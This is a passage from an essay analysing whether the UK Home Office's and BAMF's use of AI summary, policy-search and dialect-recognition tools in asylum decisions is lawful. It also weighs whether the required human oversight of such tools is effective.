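Neither the AI Act nor the Asylum Procedures Regulation binds the Home Office. The British equivalent of Article 22 now comes from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which treats a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it. When organisations assess whether involvement was meaningful, they must consider, among other things, how far profiling determined the result. Ministers can specify by regulation when human involvement counts as meaningful, which gives the government some control over a test that applies to its own departments.

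An officer who reads the transcript, weighs the evidence and writes reasons is clearly meaningfully involved. An officer who reads only the summary does the job poorly but still chooses the outcome. British courts may consider *SCHUFA*, though it doesn't bind them, and the summary tool would probably fall outside the test for the same reason as in the EU. Challenges to how the Home Office introduced the tools and what it tells applicants are more promising.

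In March 2026, three barristers, Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, set out such challenges in an 84-page opinion for Open Rights Group. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims* summarises it. They concluded that aspects of the Home Office's use of its summary and policy-search tools were likely to be unlawful. The opinion is legal advice paid for by a campaign group, not a ruling, so its weight depends on the strength of its arguments.

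The *Tameside* duty, named after a 1970s case, requires public bodies to take reasonable steps to inform themselves before they act. The barristers argue that this may give the Home Office a heightened duty to investigate the tools' accuracy, bias and effect on decisions, and whether a method without AI could save as much time. Their argument is stronger because the pilot could not have detected a moderate fall in decision quality. However, the Home Office did run a pilot, and courts usually intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient, so a judge could find the research poor but lawful.

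The barristers also argue that officers who rely on a summary may overlook relevant evidence or make a material error of fact. This argument adds little to an individual applicant's case, since a judge can already correct a decision that ignored the second police visit, whether a program or an officer caused the omission. It matters more in a case against the tool itself, where lawyers could argue that the system makes such errors predictable.

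Their argument about fairness is stronger. They say that applicants have a right to know that officers are using AI on their claims, to know how, and to receive the summary. Applicants are well placed to correct a summary of their own words. The Home Office could answer that the summary is only an internal note and that applicants can already see the interview record, on which the decision should rest. That answer holds only if officers rely on the record, and the department has not measured whether they do.

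Data protection law offers another way to correct the summary. People can ask an organisation to correct inaccurate personal data and complete data that are incomplete for their purpose. The woman could argue that a summary without the second visit is incomplete, even if every sentence in it is true. But she would have to know the summary existed, obtain a copy and object before the decision. The Home Office doesn't tell applicants that it has used the tool.

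The equality argument has the most useful precedent. Public bodies must consider how their policies affect groups such as women and ethnic minorities, and the barristers say the Home Office can't show it has done so without publishing its assessment. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty because they had not checked whether their facial-recognition software was biased by race or sex. The police pointed out that officers reviewed every match before acting on it, but the judges were not persuaded, partly because people make mistakes too. The case was about policing, but the Home Office would have similar difficulty if it relied on its officers to make up for missing tests. The Home Office says it has assessed the tools' effects on equality, so much would depend on what the unpublished documents contain.

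Ministers' main answer to critics is that officers decide every claim and must read all the evidence. If officers follow that rule, the arguments about overlooked evidence and fairness become much weaker. Following it doesn't weaken the arguments about inquiry and equality, which concern what the department checked before it gave officers the tools.

The Home Office has also admitted, in reply to a parliamentary question, that it did not follow the principles of the government's own *AI Playbook*, one of which calls for meaningful human control at the right stages. It cited the timing of the pilots, but Alsherif and Deen point out that the government published the playbook in February 2025, before either tool's full rollout. The pilots' timing therefore doesn't explain why the department didn't apply the playbook afterwards. Departing from the playbook isn't automatically unlawful, because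 it is only guidance.

### Does a duty to supervise protect anyone?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. The policies then give a false sense of security and make it easier for governments to adopt faulty tools. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the officer who failed to notice.

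The experiments on human and machine decisions support part of Green's argument, but in some of them people corrected more mistakes than they introduced, so concluding that oversight never works would be too strong. The argument is most persuasive for outputs an officer cannot check, such as a deception score, and weaker for a country-information answer that links to its source.

Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using it is appropriate and that the planned form of oversight works. The public would have a chance to review the evidence. An asylum office that wanted to use dialect recognition would have to show that its officers can tell correct warnings from incorrect ones, and BAMF has never published such evidence.

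Defenders of the AI Act can reply that oversight is only one of its requirements, and that others do not depend on an officer staying alert at the end of a long interview. Providers of high-risk tools must test them against measures and thresholds set in advance, build in automatic logs, and declare their accuracy to the authorities that use them. Where appropriate, they must also report how well the tool works for particular groups.

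Complying with these duties could have exposed the apparent fault in BAMF's results for Sudanese applicants. If the software wrongly flags about 15 per cent of a group, BAMF could estimate that rate to within five percentage points from roughly 200 recordings of people whose origin it has confirmed. It could also use the logs to check whether officers open dialect results only when they already doubt an applicant. Neither task would be expensive for an agency that runs thousands of tests a year.

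This reply is limited, because the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum, and providers declare the accuracy figures to the agency, not to applicants. None of these duties apply to exempt tools, so the reply does not help an applicant when such a tool's summary omits a crucial fact.

The testing rules also focus on the software. A program that is right 80 per cent of the time could pass its test and still lead to worse decisions if officers reject only the answers that favour applicants. Article 14 arguably requires more, because it calls for tools that people can oversee "effectively", and a provider can't know whether a tool meets that requirement without testing it with the people who will use it. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards should draw on research into how people and AI work together. Those standards are overdue, so there is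 still time for them to require a trial in which asylum officers decide the same closed cases with and without the tool.
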